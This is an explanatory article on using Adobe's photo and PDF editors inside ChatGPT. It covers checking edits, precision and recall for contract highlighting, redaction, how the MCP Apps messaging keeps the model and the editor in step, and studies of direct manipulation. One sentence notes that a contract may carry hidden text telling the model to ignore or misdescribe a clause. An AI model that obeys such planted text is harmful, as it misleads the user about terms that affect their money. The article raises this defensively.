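Users can avoid some of these faults by stating their requirements at the start. techtiff recommends giving ChatGPT the dimensions, crop rules and export format along with the job, and saying where it should pause for review. For a set of photos, the batch editing skill processes the first image, shows it before and after, and waits for approval, so the user can catch faults before they are repeated in the rest.

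For a single image or design, a check of a minute or two is usually enough:

1. View the picture at 100% and follow the edge of every area that was selected.
2. Compare it with the original, including the parts that should not have changed.
3. Look for flat white or black patches where there used to be detail.
4. Read every word of a design aloud, especially names, dates, prices and phone numbers.
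5. Check the fonts, the line breaks and, in a longer design, every page.
6. Confirm the pixel dimensions and file format, then open the downloaded file outside ChatGPT.
7. Keep the original photo and an editable copy of the design.

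## Revising and marking up a PDF

Adobe's main example for the PDF editor is a freelance contract in which the user wants to find every passage about payment. Mistakes are harder to see here than in the latte photo, where a badly removed napkin usually leaves a smudge on the table. A contract with a missed clause or a wrong number still looks normal.

### The freelance contract, step by step

The user saves a spare copy of the contract and opens the PDF in the side panel. They then find the paragraph on payment terms, highlight it by hand and send it back to ChatGPT as context.

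In the example Stout describes, the user then asks ChatGPT to have the Adobe plugin highlight the other sections about payments or invoicing. This is a reasonable first prompt, but it doesn't specify what counts as "about payments". A fuller version might be: "Highlight every other passage that affects how much the freelancer earns, when the money arrives, or whether it arrives at all. Include expenses, deposits, taxes, cancellation and the schedules."

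The last step is to read the highlighted passages together. Suppose an invented contract for a photographer has these three:

- **Clause 4:** The client pays $4,000 within thirty (30) days of receiving an invoice.
- **Clause 7:** The photographer may send an invoice once the client has approved the photos.
- **Schedule B:** The client pays two installments of $1,800, each within 45 days.

The deadlines conflict, and the installments add up to $3,600, which is $400 short. A less obvious problem is that clause 7 gives the client no deadline for approving the photos, so the 30 days in clause 4 might never begin. Each clause looks fine by itself, but ChatGPT can help look for conflicts between them. The photographer and the client still have to settle which figures they meant.

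Users can also ask for notes on the PDF. Adobe's *How to Use AI to Summarise Contracts*, a guide for law and business students, suggests sticky notes with key takeaways, short notes beside highlighted text, or a summary at the start of the document. These are useful in a private copy, but they stay in the file until someone deletes them, so the photographer should check for leftover notes before sending the contract to the client.

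Adobe has built a similar feature for Claude called Document Review. Claude analyzes a file and places its recommendations and annotations in the Acrobat editor. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported this in *Adobe adds Acrobat to Claude plugin, plans Gemini integration*, five days before the ChatGPT editors came out.

### Checking what the search missed

A search like this can highlight a passage that has nothing to do with payment, or miss one that does. Precision and recall measure these errors separately. Precision is the share of highlighted passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the search highlighted.

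Suppose the photographer reads the whole contract and finds nine relevant passages. ChatGPT highlighted eight passages, including six of those nine.

- Precision is 6/8, or 75%. The other two highlights are on a clause about crediting the photographer by name and one about keeping business records.
- Recall is 6/9, or about 67%. The search missed a cancellation clause that halves the fee, a clause that lets the client deduct the cost of corrections, and a line in a schedule that voids any claim made more than 90 days after delivery.

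The two needless highlights take the photographer perhaps a minute to read, but the missed line about the 90 days could cost the whole $4,000. So for contracts, recall matters much more than precision, and it makes sense to ask for a broad search. If a second prompt highlights 14 passages and eight are relevant, precision drops to 57% but recall rises to 89%, which is a better result for this job.

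Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, which treats both kinds of error alike. The first search has an F1 score of 71%. A search with six correct highlights, three unnecessary ones and only two misses would have the same score but would be safer for the photographer. Comparing contract tools by F1 therefore requires checking their recall too.

In its guide, Adobe lists "enhanced accuracy" among the benefits of using Acrobat in ChatGPT for contracts, but gives no precision, recall or error rate. It also tells readers to verify AI summaries against the original document and leaves them responsible for accuracy. Test results for a language model alone would only roughly indicate the plugin's accuracy, which also depends on how well the software extracts text and places highlights.

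Precision is easy to check, since the user only has to read the highlights. Checking recall means looking at the parts without any:

1. Ask ChatGPT to list every passage it highlighted, with page and clause numbers, and compare the list with the panel. A passage may appear in the answer but have no highlight in the PDF.
2. Search the PDF for "pay", "fee", "invoice", "expense", "deposit", "deduct", "refund", "tax" and the currency symbol. Searching for "pay" also finds "payable" and "repayment".
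3. Ask again from another angle, such as "Which clauses could delay or reduce the photographer's income?" New passages show that the first search was incomplete. No new passages prove little, because the model may miss the same clause twice.
4. Read the definitions, the schedules and the clauses on approval, cancellation and ownership, where payment terms often appear without the word "payment".

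For a short contract, it is better to read everything. Twelve pages of 400 words take about 20 minutes at 240 words a minute.

Reading every page without highlights may not be practical with a long agreement, but the user could check a random sample. If 60 pages have no highlights, the user could read 15 of them. Two missed passages in those 15 pages would suggest roughly six more in the other 45. This estimate is crude, but it is enough to show that the document needs another search.

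### Highlighting, changing text and redacting

Once the photographer and the client agree on 45 days, someone has to change the wording of clause 4. Editing, highlighting and redacting are separate operations, and redacting removes text permanently. The table shows how to do each in ChatGPT.

| | Effect on the words | By hand | By prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highlighting** | None; a colored mark lies over them | Yes | Yes, as in the contract example |
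| **Changing text** | New words replace the old ones | Yes | The prompt opens the file, and the user usually types the change |
| **Redaction** | The software deletes them and normally leaves a solid box | Yes in Adobe's April 2026 instructions; not confirmed for the September panel | Yes, but the user may have to mark the text |

Adobe's instructions for changing text have moved toward having users make the edits themselves. In the December 2025 version of *Edit and organize PDFs in ChatGPT*, the user asked Acrobat in one sample prompt to update their contact details and correct typos. In the August 2026 version, the prompt was just "edit this PDF", and the user then selected **Edit** and made the changes. In an example from Adobe's *Acrobat for ChatGPT overview*, the user asks for a recipe to serve two people instead of four, but still changes the serving size by hand.

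These instructions all predate the September editor, which may allow more edits by prompt. After asking for a wording change, the user should check the page, because the chat could show the new wording while the PDF stays the same. If the change is to a name or number that appears several times, the user should also search the PDF for the old version.

Redaction needs the most care. Proper redaction removes the text, such as a bank account number, from the file. Drawing a black rectangle over the number only hides it, and anyone who receives the file may be able to copy the digits from underneath.

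Adobe has described redaction in ChatGPT in two ways. In Adobe's January 2026 example, the user asked ChatGPT to redact the personal information in a medical report. By April, Adobe was telling users to select the text or areas in the editor and apply the redactions themselves. OpenAI suggests a prompt that asks ChatGPT to redact all Social Security numbers, bank account numbers and home addresses, then summarize the redactions.

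It is safest to treat the redaction prompt as a first pass, since one missed account number can defeat the purpose. The user can test the downloaded file by searching for part of each removed number, then trying to select and copy the text around each box. Names may also remain in comments or in the document's properties. Because the unredacted original has already gone to OpenAI and Adobe, redacting it in ChatGPT hides the information only from people who receive the finished copy.

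Acrobat's AI Assistant, which is separate from the ChatGPT plugin, has clearer safeguards. Adobe says it shows a proposed change and lets the user accept it or skip to the next instance. According to Adobe's *Edit PDFs via chat overview*, it also asks before doing anything irreversible. Adobe's instructions for ChatGPT mention only a preview of the results, which the user confirms or saves.

### Why PDF text is awkward to edit

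Changing "thirty (30)" to "forty-five (45)" takes a few seconds in a word processor. The program stores the paragraph as continuous text and recalculates the line breaks after every edit, moving later paragraphs down if needed.

The program that creates a PDF has to lay out the paragraphs in advance, as O'Reilly's *Chapter 6. Text and Fonts* explains, and the PDF normally stores the result. Each page consists largely of instructions to draw certain characters in a certain font at a certain position, so a PDF looks much the same on every computer but has little room for new words.

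The new deadline is four characters longer than the old one, so at about 5.5 points per character, it needs another 22 points (0.3 inches) of width. If the line has only 10 points to spare, a word has to move to the next line. If the paragraph then runs onto an extra line, it needs about 14 more points of height, which the page may not have.

Full Acrobat deals with part of this problem by grouping the characters into text boxes and reflowing each paragraph within its own box. But a longer paragraph does not push down the box below it or continue on the next page, according to Adobe's *Edit text in PDFs*. So clause 4 could run into clause 5. The ChatGPT panel uses Acrobat tools and probably has the same limit, but Adobe's instructions for ChatGPT do not cover reflow.

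A missing font can prevent users from editing a PDF's text. A PDF can have its fonts embedded in the file, which lets any computer display the text correctly. But Adobe says that in full Acrobat, users can change the wording only if they have the font installed. If the font is only embedded, they can change just its color or size. The same page also describes Acrobat substituting a fallback font, such as Minion Pro, so an edit may go through with slightly different letters. Adobe's ChatGPT instructions do not explain which fonts the panel can use.

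Scanned contracts are harder still, because each page is a photo. Software has to recognize the letters, a process called optical character recognition (OCR), before anyone can search or edit the words. A quick test is to try selecting a word in the PDF. If that fails, the page probably has no searchable text.

Adobe does document OCR in ChatGPT, mainly to extract information such as text and tables from scans. Adobe tells users to check that the resulting summary or table is accurate. OpenAI gives the example of turning a scanned financial report into an Excel file. The instructions for correcting a scan in place are for full Acrobat, which, according to Adobe, makes an editable copy and tries to match the original font. Even in Acrobat, the text can come out garbled when OCR looks for the nearest font on the computer. Adobe's *Text becomes garbled when editing scanned PDFs in Acrobat (Windows)*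 attributes this to a setting that users can turn off.

OCR errors also affect the search for payment clauses. If the software reads "30 days" as "80 days", ChatGPT may report a conflict that does not exist. If the software can't read a faint schedule, the search may miss every clause in it. Each number from a scan is worth checking against the image.

### Signed contracts, shifted text and wrong copies

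A signed contract should stay as it is. Software can detect changes made after a digital signature and may warn about them. A scanned or pasted picture of a signature doesn't offer that protection, so someone could change 30 days to 45 and the signature would still look valid. The photographer should highlight only a copy, and put any agreed change in an amendment that both sides sign.

After changing text, the user should compare the old and new pages side by side for layout faults, such as overlapping lines, a cut-off last line, or a word in a different font. Clause numbers also need checking. If someone types in a new clause 5, existing references to clause 5 will probably stay the same and point to the wrong clause. For changes longer than a sentence or two, it is better to edit the original word-processor file and make a new PDF. If that file is missing, users can ask the plugin to convert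 the PDF to Word, though the conversion may also shift the layout.

A contract from someone else may also contain hidden text that instructs the model to ignore or misdescribe a clause, so the user should check important answers against the visible pages.

The photographer can easily send the wrong copy. After one editing session, they may have the original on a laptop, the upload in the chat, the edited version in the panel and an earlier download. Adobe warned in August that Acrobat work done in ChatGPT does not save automatically to the user's Adobe account. The user has to either download it or select **Open in Acrobat** and save it to Adobe's cloud storage.

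Clear file names help, such as "contract-original", "contract-highlighted" and "contract-45-days". Before emailing the last one, the photographer should open the attachment itself and check that clause 4 has the new deadline and that no private highlights or notes remain.

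## How the conversation and the editor stay in step

When someone brightens the latte photo with a slider, Adobe's server, the editor in the side panel and the language model behind ChatGPT may each have different information about the change. The server stores the photo and edits it. The editor displays the result and holds details such as the brush marks. The model may have only a short description of what has happened so far. If ChatGPT's answer doesn't match the picture, one of the three may be working from an older version.

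### From a prompt to an open panel

Adobe linked its December 2025 apps to MCP in its announcement, so the current plugin very likely uses it too. The part of the standard that covers interactive panels is MCP Apps, which dates from January 2026, according to mcp.directory's *MCP Apps Spec 2026*. OpenAI's *Plugins*, a guide for developers, explains how ChatGPT uses it. Getting from a prompt to a panel takes four steps:

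1. The plugin's server gives ChatGPT a list of its tools, with a description of each one and the inputs it accepts.
2. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, such as the file and the size of an adjustment.
3. The server runs the tool and returns a result.
4. If the tool has an interface attached, ChatGPT fetches it, displays it and passes it the inputs and the result.

In the second step, according to Fast Company Middle East, ChatGPT chooses how to use Adobe's tools, sometimes combines them in unscripted ways, and can draw on its memory of the user's past conversations. Two people who type the same vague prompt may therefore get different edits. Adobe can give ChatGPT some guidance through general instructions on the plugin's server, which could specify, for example, that one tool has to run before another. ChatGPT began reading such instructions in May 2026, according to OpenAI's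 *Plugin UI changelog*.

In the fourth step, ChatGPT loads the interface in a sandboxed iframe, as Model Context Protocol's *@modelcontextprotocol/ext-apps* describes. An iframe is a web page inside another web page, and the sandbox restricts its access to the page around it. Because the editor can't read the conversation directly, it and ChatGPT exchange short messages in a format called JSON-RPC. Each message names a function and supplies some values.

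OpenAI also forbids plugin developers from collecting or reconstructing the full chat log. A tool can request a brief note on what the user wants, but only if the task requires one. Adobe should therefore receive the request to remove the napkin without the rest of the discussion about the social media post.

One edit may take two tool calls, because OpenAI advises developers to keep tools that change data separate from tools that open an interface. Otherwise, the panel could reload too often. For example, the model might call one tool to remove the napkin and another to show the new picture.

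### What a tool result contains

A tool result has separate parts for the model and the interface. The table applies OpenAI's format to the napkin removal, with invented contents.

| Part of the result | Main reader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `structuredContent` | The model and the editor | The new version number and the type of edit |
| `content` | The model | "Removed the marked object" |
| `_meta` | The editor | Data for drawing the preview and the sliders |
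| File reference | The model or the editor | An ID for the edited photo |

ChatGPT hides the `_meta` part from the model, which makes it a good place for bulky technical data. For example, an uncompressed mask for a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photo contains 12 million values, one for each pixel. The editor needs them to draw the edge of the selection, but they would only clutter the conversation. The hidden data still passes through ChatGPT on its way to the panel, so OpenAI's systems handle it.

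Programs can pass a file by its ID instead of copying the whole image into every message. In ChatGPT, an interface can upload a file with `window.openai.uploadFile`, let the user pick an existing one with `window.openai.selectFiles`, or get a download link with `window.openai.getFileDownloadUrl`. This is probably how people can move between the editor and the chat without uploading the photo again.

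The model doesn't automatically see every image that has an ID. If it needs to see an image later in the conversation, the interface can add the image's ID to the `imageIds` list. Otherwise, the model may have a record of version 2 without having seen it.

### How edits get back to the model

An interface can pass on the user's actions in several ways. OpenAI recommends the standard MCP Apps functions for new interfaces. The functions that begin with `window.openai` are either older equivalents or extras that the standard doesn't cover.

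| Action | MCP Apps function | ChatGPT function |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool | `tools/call` | `window.openai.callTool` |
| Add to the model's context | `ui/update-model-context` | Text in the saved state, through `window.openai.setWidgetState` |
| Post a message in the chat | `ui/message` | `window.openai.sendFollowUpMessage` |
| Save the panel's state | None | `window.openai.setWidgetState` |

The editor can use a tool call to send a new slider value to Adobe's server and get the changed photo back without involving the model. Developers can make a tool available to the model, to the interface or to both. ChatGPT and other host programs should hide interface-only tools from the model, according to nanohub-mcp's *MCP Apps (interactive ui:// resources)*, a guide for developers. If Adobe makes its slider tools interface-only, users can move the sliders but the model can't.

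A context update gives the model information for its future turns, so if the user moves a slider while ChatGPT is still writing an answer, that answer will probably not reflect the change. An interface can also post a message in the chat that ChatGPT can respond to directly.

The PDF editor could use either method for the highlighted payment clause. The user sends the passage back to ChatGPT as a separate step, so some context may not reach the model until that step.

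The saved state can include `modelContent`, which the model reads, and `privateContent`, which it does not. The zoom level, for instance, could go in `privateContent`. This state belongs to one open panel, and OpenAI tells developers not to use it for lasting storage. They should keep the document itself, and anything else needed in later conversations, on a server.

### The latte edit as a series of messages

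Adobe does not appear to have published the messages its editors exchange with ChatGPT. The table below is reconstructed from the general documentation, so Adobe's real sequence may differ. The tool names, version numbers and coordinates are invented.

At the start, version 1 of the photo is open in the panel. The user brushes over the napkin and types "remove the napkin from the table, then let me adjust the brightness". Once the napkin is gone, the user moves the brightness slider to 15. To keep the example short, the slider affects the whole photo, not just the cup.

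| Step | Message | Information the model has | Information the editor has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Editor to Adobe: `tools/call` with `save_selection {"version": 1, "mask": "..."}`; Adobe returns the ID `s1` | Version 1 is open | Version 1 and the exact brushed area |
| 2 | Editor to ChatGPT: `ui/update-model-context` with `{"version": 1, "selection": "s1", "box": [620, 410, 180, 140]}` | Version 1 has a marked area at these coordinates | No change |
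| 3 | Model to Adobe: `tools/call` with `remove_object {"version": 1, "selection": "s1"}` | The user's prompt, which identifies the object as a napkin | Still version 1 |
| 4 | Adobe to model: `{"version": 2, "edit": "object removed"}` | Version 2 exists, without the object | Still version 1 |
| 5 | Model to Adobe: `tools/call` with `show_editor {"version": 2, "controls": ["brightness"]}` | No change | Still version 1 |
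| 6 | ChatGPT to editor: `ui/notifications/tool-result` with `{"version": 2, "controls": ["brightness"]}` | The panel should now show version 2 | Version 2, with the slider at 0 |
| 7 | Editor to Adobe: `tools/call` with `adjust_image {"version": 2, "brightness": 15}`; Adobe returns version 3 | Still version 2 | Version 3, with the slider at 15 |
| 8 | Editor to ChatGPT: `ui/update-model-context` with `{"version": 3, "brightness": 15}` | Version 3, with brightness at 15, from the next turn | No change |

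The four numbers in the box are the left edge, top edge, width and height of the marked area in pixels. ChatGPT relays the editor's tool calls to Adobe, so steps 1 and 7 pass through ChatGPT but not through the model.

After step 4, the model has newer information than the editor until the editor is updated in step 6. After step 7, the editor has the newer information, and the model receives it only if the editor sends the update in step 8. If Adobe left that step out or the message failed, the user would see a brighter photo while the model's record still ended at version 2.

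Even after step 8, the model in this example has only a few words and numbers about the new versions. If the user asks whether the table looks natural where the napkin used to be, ChatGPT has to get the edited image first, or its answer will be a guess.

### The possible link to plugin extensions

OpenAI announced plugin extensions on the same day that Adobe released the editors, and the two sound alike. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* that extensions let developers build interactive panels that people use while they chat, as well as viewers for particular file types. Those features would suit a photo editor and a PDF editor well.

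But neither company appears to have confirmed that Adobe built its editors this way. Stout's report describes the editors without mentioning plugin extensions, and 杨's report on those extensions does not mention Adobe.

The documentation contains only weak clues about whether Adobe used plugin extensions. At the end of August, OpenAI's guide listed four layouts for plugin interfaces: a card in the chat, a row of cards, a full-screen view and a small floating window. It did not list a side panel, which might suggest that Adobe used something newer. But OpenAI already recommended the full-screen view for editing and kept the chat's text box available in it. All the functions in the reconstruction also existed before plugin extensions, so Adobe could have built the exchange of information without them.

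### How much of the editing the model sees

Adobe's promise, as Stout reports it, is about convenience: no repeated explanations and no second upload.

Some supporters of the underlying technology make stronger claims. The launch post for MCP Apps, which mcp.directory quotes, describes the model as "seeing what users do" in an interface. Two developers behind MCP-UI, a forerunner of MCP Apps, told the Linux Foundation's AAIF project that a user's click goes to the host program, which passes it through the model. If that were true of every click and slider movement in Adobe's editors, the model would have a complete record of the session.

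ChatGPT's documentation doesn't guarantee that the model will receive every edit a user makes in an editor. An interface can call a tool directly, keep part of its state private and add only selected information to the model's context. OpenAI recommends direct tool calls for small actions inside a panel. A developer could build an editor that sends every edit to the model, but Adobe has not claimed to have done so.

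Adobe can keep its promise without sending the model a complete record of the user's edits, such as each brushstroke. If the server stores the latest version of the photo, the model can request the next edit with only the photo's ID and version number, and the user doesn't have to upload anything again.

There are also good reasons not to send the model every change. Moving a slider from 0 to 15 can produce 15 values, but only the last matters to the conversation. Sending them all would take up space in the model's context, and host programs may limit how often an interface can send requests. Adobe's editors could reasonably wait until the user releases the slider and send only the final value.

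Users can test whether ChatGPT picks up edits made by hand. In the image editor, they can note the current saturation, turn it all the way down, and then ask ChatGPT whether the photo is in color or in black and white, without mentioning the change. If the answer is wrong, the model did not receive or use the latest edit, so it is safer to describe manual changes in later prompts. A correct answer suggests that the model used the edit, but the test covers only saturation, and the model may have received the slider's value without seeing the picture.

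### When ChatGPT and the editor disagree

If ChatGPT calls the photo dark after the user has brightened it, the model may still be working from version 2. The user can wait for the edit to finish, then start the next prompt by describing the change: "I raised the brightness to 15 by hand. Please work from the version now open in the editor." If ChatGPT still misjudges how the photo looks, the user can download the edited photo and attach it to the chat. This requires a second upload but should make clear which image to look at.

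Outdated information can also cause errors in the next edit. Suppose the brightness is at 15 and the user asks for 25. If the brightness is still 0 in the model's record, the model may ask Adobe to add 25. This would bring the total to 40 if Adobe applied it to version 3. Applying it to version 2 would give the right brightness but lose any other manual changes in version 3. A server can prevent this by rejecting requests that name an outdated version, but Adobe has not explained whether its server does so. Checking the sliders before asking for more changes is worthwhile after a mix of prompts and manual edits.

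Undoing a change can cause the same kind of mismatch. Stout does not mention an undo button, but moving the slider back to 0 has a similar effect. If the editor doesn't report the change, the model's record still has the brightness at 15. If the user then asks ChatGPT to undo the brightening, it could subtract 15 from a photo that is already back to normal.

Lowering the brightness by the same amount does not always restore the original image, because pale areas such as the milk foam may have permanently lost detail when the software saved the brighter version. It is better to undo a manual edit in the editor and then tell ChatGPT which edits remain, for example, "I removed the brightness change. Keep the napkin removal."

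Selections can be misleading because the model may have only their coordinates. In the reconstruction, only the user's prompt indicates that the marked area contains a napkin. "Remove this" might still work, since Adobe's server has the exact selection. "Make this match the cup" is riskier, because the model may have to infer what "this" is. Users can avoid the problem by naming the object as well as marking it, as in "the white napkin I marked, to the left of the cup".

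Cropping can make coordinates wrong. If the user cuts 100 pixels off the left side of the photo, the left edge of the napkin moves from 620 to 520. A tool call with the old coordinates would affect an area 100 pixels too far to the right. Marking the object again after cropping, rotating or resizing the photo avoids this. With a PDF, giving the page and clause number along with the highlight serves the same purpose.

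An older panel may also remain further up in the conversation. Each panel has its own temporary state, so an old one could still show version 1, with the napkin on the table. Someone who edits the photo there might lose the later edits or create a second branch of the work. It is safest to use only the newest panel and, if in doubt, to ask ChatGPT to open the latest version.

Users may lose their last change if they close a panel too quickly. Under MCP Apps, the host program notifies the interface before removing it, but the interface has little time to save. It is safer to wait for the picture to update after moving a slider before closing the panel.

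If the panel seems stuck, ChatGPT may be waiting for permission. When a tool needs approval, ChatGPT sends the inputs to the interface only after the user agrees, so the chat is the first place to look for a request. OpenAI requires developers to treat uploading a file to an outside service as a change, so opening a photo in Adobe should bring up a request even for someone who has allowed read actions without approval. Since June 2026, people with personal accounts have been able to choose how often apps ask for approval.

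Users lose much of this context when they start a new chat. ChatGPT attaches an anonymous conversation ID to each tool call, which lets Adobe link requests from the same session, but a new conversation probably has a different ID. ChatGPT may remember that the user likes warm colors, but that won't identify the latest version of the latte photo. Users who have signed in to Adobe can reopen work they saved there, but the file may not include the reasons for the edits or the current selection.

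The easiest remedy is to go back to the old conversation. Anyone who needs a new one can ask ChatGPT for a list of the edits and their settings, check it against the editor and correct any errors. They can then download the latest version of the photo and attach it to the new conversation with the list. For a flyer, it is better to save the design in Adobe Express and continue from there.

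## Choosing between a prompt, the embedded editor and the full Adobe application

A user could fix the latte photo with a prompt, in the interactive editor or in Photoshop, and the results might look the same. The main differences are how long the job takes, how precisely the user can control the edit, and how easy it is to change the picture later.

A prompt works well when the goal is easy to describe and more than one result would be acceptable. "Make this photo warmer" takes a few seconds to type, and a beginner doesn't need to know which setting controls warmth. Prompts also suit repetitive work, because one request can apply to 40 photos.

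Direct editing is better when a place or an amount is easier to show than to describe, such as which of three napkins to remove or how bright to make the cup.

The full Adobe applications are for work that people build up in parts and return to later. In Photoshop, a designer can cut a bottle out of one photo, place it on its own layer above another photo, and still move it a month later without disturbing the background. Combining pictures like this is called compositing. Photoshop also gives exact control over output settings, such as the color profile a print shop asks for. Users can still work with prompts there, through Photoshop's own AI Assistant. According to Adobe (2026), they can describe a result such as a new background or better organized layers.

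If the choice isn't obvious, it makes sense to start with a prompt and choose the next step based on what goes wrong. Users can mark the right object if ChatGPT changed the wrong one, or use the slider if it changed the right object by the wrong amount. If the panel has no control for the job, they can open the file in the full application. Adobe seems to have planned for this order. Forest Key, its vice president for Firefly and agentic AI, described the plugin to Fast Company Middle East as a "progressive disclosure of more fine control", in which people begin with ordinary language and small controls then appear.

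### Research on combining prompts with direct editing

Computer scientists call this kind of hands-on control direct manipulation, a term Ben Shneiderman coined about 40 years ago. The object stays visible, people act on it by pointing or dragging, and they can see each change immediately and reverse it.

*DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023), presented at the CHI conference in 2024, was an early test of the idea with a chatbot. Its interface for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, let people select a word or shape before typing a prompt. They could also drag objects into the prompt, undo changes and reuse an old prompt as a button. Twelve people with experience of programming and ChatGPT completed 288 tasks in total, editing text, code and simple vector drawings with this interface and with a replica of ordinary ChatGPT.

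| Average result | ChatGPT replica | DirectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 1 min 57 s | 56 s |
| Prompts per task | 3.67 | 1.90 |
| Words per prompt | 19.98 | 5.83 |
| Closeness to the target, as rated by participants (out of 5) | 3.89 | 4.84 |
| Tasks that reached the three-minute limit | 35% | 8% |

The paper's main claims, that people were 50% faster and used 50% fewer prompts, fit these averages. Its claim that they were 25% more successful is weaker because it appears to rest on participants' ratings of their own work.

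The tasks also favored pointing, because three of the four for each kind of material involved changing a specific part, such as replacing five words with synonyms. The fourth changed all of the material, such as putting a whole passage into the future tense, and participants did that without selecting anything.

With code, participants got about equally close to the target in both interfaces. They could name the exact part they meant, such as "the first inner for loop", which was much harder with a drawing or a long paragraph. Similarly, in Adobe's editors, it is probably easier to describe an edit to a contract with numbered clauses than an edit to a photo of a crowded table.

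In *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*, Park, George and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of marking an image. They asked 30 designers and design students to change AI-generated pictures by brushing over an area with a mouse and typing a prompt, by drawing arrows and circles and writing short notes with a pen, and by combining typing and drawing.

Changing the direction an object faced took an average of 16.9 seconds with the pen and 30.3 seconds with a typed prompt, not counting the time the AI model took to generate the image. The pen was also faster for spatial edits as a group, which included moving and resizing. Speed did not differ significantly for adding an object, changing its shape or adding a pattern. When participants could choose, 27 of the 30 combined words and drawing to add an object. One explained that it is easier to write "golden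 retriever" than to sketch one.

The slower method in this study resembled Adobe's brush, so the study does not support the brush. In both that method and the napkin example, the user brushes over an area and types a request. The faster method relied on arrows and sketches, which Stout's report on the Adobe editor does not mention. A brush can show which napkin to move, but the user still has to describe where it should go.

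In *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing*, Amin, Dutoit and colleagues (2026) studied Atelier, an experimental editor with controls closer to Adobe's changing sliders. When a user types a request such as "make the leaves pop", an AI model examines the photo, chooses one to six controls and sets their starting values. Twelve people with intermediate or professional editing experience edited one photo with these controls and another without them. Both versions of the editor had object selection, a lasso and generative fill.

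Eleven of the twelve participants preferred the version with AI-chosen controls, and the other had no preference. Sessions averaged about 17 minutes with either version, but participants made more than twice as many manual adjustments per minute with the AI-chosen controls. They mostly used the AI's proposals as starting points, accepting only 35% unchanged on average.

Six participants felt more in control without the AI-chosen sliders, and three felt more in control with them. Ratings of control were also lower with the AI, although with only 12 people the difference was barely statistically significant. In interviews, participants had little idea why the software proposed particular controls and values. One turned the sliders all the way up and still couldn't make the effect strong enough.

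Atelier kept a full set of ordinary controls in a sidebar. Adobe's ChatGPT panel shows controls that suit the request, so users could lose more control there. A user who keeps getting the wrong sliders may be better off in Photoshop, which has all the controls.

### How far these studies apply to Adobe's editors

None of these studies tested the Adobe plugin. The participants were mostly programmers, designers or experienced image editors, and they did assigned tasks in sessions of no more than about 90 minutes. Beginners might benefit more from pointing because they don't know the technical terms, but they might also be slower to notice a bad edit. None of the studies had outside experts judge the finished work, so it is unclear whether people produced better results or only found the work more comfortable.

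The DirectGPT study used drawings made of separate circles and lines, so its results apply more readily to an Express design than to a photo, where software first has to find the object. The text it used was unformatted, and none of the three studies covered PDFs.

AI models have also improved a great deal since GPT-3.5, which sometimes removed a smiley face's eyes when asked to remove its nose. Today's models should make fewer such mistakes, so pointing probably saves less time now, though the advantage is unlikely to disappear. Masson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a hidden person played the part of the computer and understood requests well. People still preferred to combine language with pointing, especially for things that were hard to describe.

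The general pattern is therefore more useful than the percentages. It is reasonable to expect pointing to help with locations and words to help with meaning and style, but not to expect the Adobe plugin to halve editing time.

### Reviews and criticism

No independent test of the September editors appears to have come out by early December 2026. Stout's report covers Adobe's announcement without testing the editors, and the latte photo and freelance contract are Adobe's examples. It is still unclear how accurately the object selection works, how long edits take, and how often ChatGPT misses a change made by hand.

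Reports on the earlier versions mainly help show who the product is for. CNET's *Photoshop in ChatGPT fixes a big AI image editing pet peeve* described the December 2025 apps as aimed at ChatGPT users rather than Photoshop users, with fewer tools and less detailed control. RedShark News' *Adobe folds Photoshop, Express, Acrobat, and more into single ChatGPT plugin*, about the August version, predicted that some projects would need pixel-level editing and correction when the chat "takes an idea and runs with it". The September editors partly address both complaints.

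May (2026) raised a broader doubt on the design site Creative Bloq. *You can now plug Adobe straight into ChatGPT* said it was "up for debate" whether having these tools inside ChatGPT was a good idea, and the headline ended with "but should you?"

When Adobe launched the August plugin, Key said that it "isn't a replacement for our flagship apps", according to Digital Camera World's *Adobe, polish my pics*. That should reassure professionals who feared losing Photoshop, but it doesn't settle whether a chat is a good place to edit pictures. Less than two months later, Adobe shifted the boundary between chat and its full apps by adding some hands-on control to ChatGPT itself.

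Moving a photo into ChatGPT to brighten a cup adds a step for someone who already has Photoshop open. The plugin makes more sense for people already working in ChatGPT, or who rarely edit images and don't want to learn or pay for Photoshop.

Agile Brand Guide's *Adobe Consolidates Its ChatGPT Presence Into a Single Plugin* suggests that companies test the plugin on one frequent, simple job, such as resizing images for social media, and measure whether it makes the job faster. The measurement should include the time people spend checking and correcting the results, because a quick edit may need ten minutes of repairs. The article also recommends deciding who will review the work, since employees outside the design team can now produce it.

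### ChatGPT's own image editing, Canva and Figma

ChatGPT can edit pictures without Adobe or a second account. The user describes a change, and OpenAI's image model produces a new version. The result is normally a flat image, so later corrections usually require another generative edit. *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) found that the model ChatGPT then used for this had the fewest failures among the image editors tested in the study.

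*EditAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence that different edits need different tools. In the study, five professional Photoshop retouchers judged 600 sets of AI edits, covering 30 types of request. A general-purpose image model produced nothing usable in 256 of the sets (43%). Specialized tools, such as those for removing objects or adjusting light, produced a usable result in 175 of those 256.

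The general model was strongest at changing an image's style. The specialized tools did best at enhancing photos and at geometric changes such as rotating and scaling. Making more attempts with the general model was less effective than adding the specialized tools. An AI judge choosing among the general model's extra attempts picked a usable edit 45% of the time, compared with 68% when it could also choose from the specialized tools' results.

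This supports the basic case for giving ChatGPT access to Photoshop's tools, but most of the researchers work at Adobe. They also used a small, openly available image model, so ChatGPT's failure rate may be quite different.

Generative editing also handles long series of edits poorly. Xu and colleagues include scores from the EdiVal benchmark, where OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 75 out of 100 for following the first instruction, 56 for the second and 40 for the third. ChatGPT may now use a better model, but going back to the original photo after a failed attempt is still sensible. In a separate comparison, the retouchers preferred results made afresh from the original in 102 cases and results the model had repeatedly reworked in 28, with 14 ties.

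ChatGPT's own editor is a good first choice for turning a photo into a watercolor or inventing a new setting. Adobe's tools are safer for cropping, straightening and adjusting light, where the rest of the photo should stay the same.

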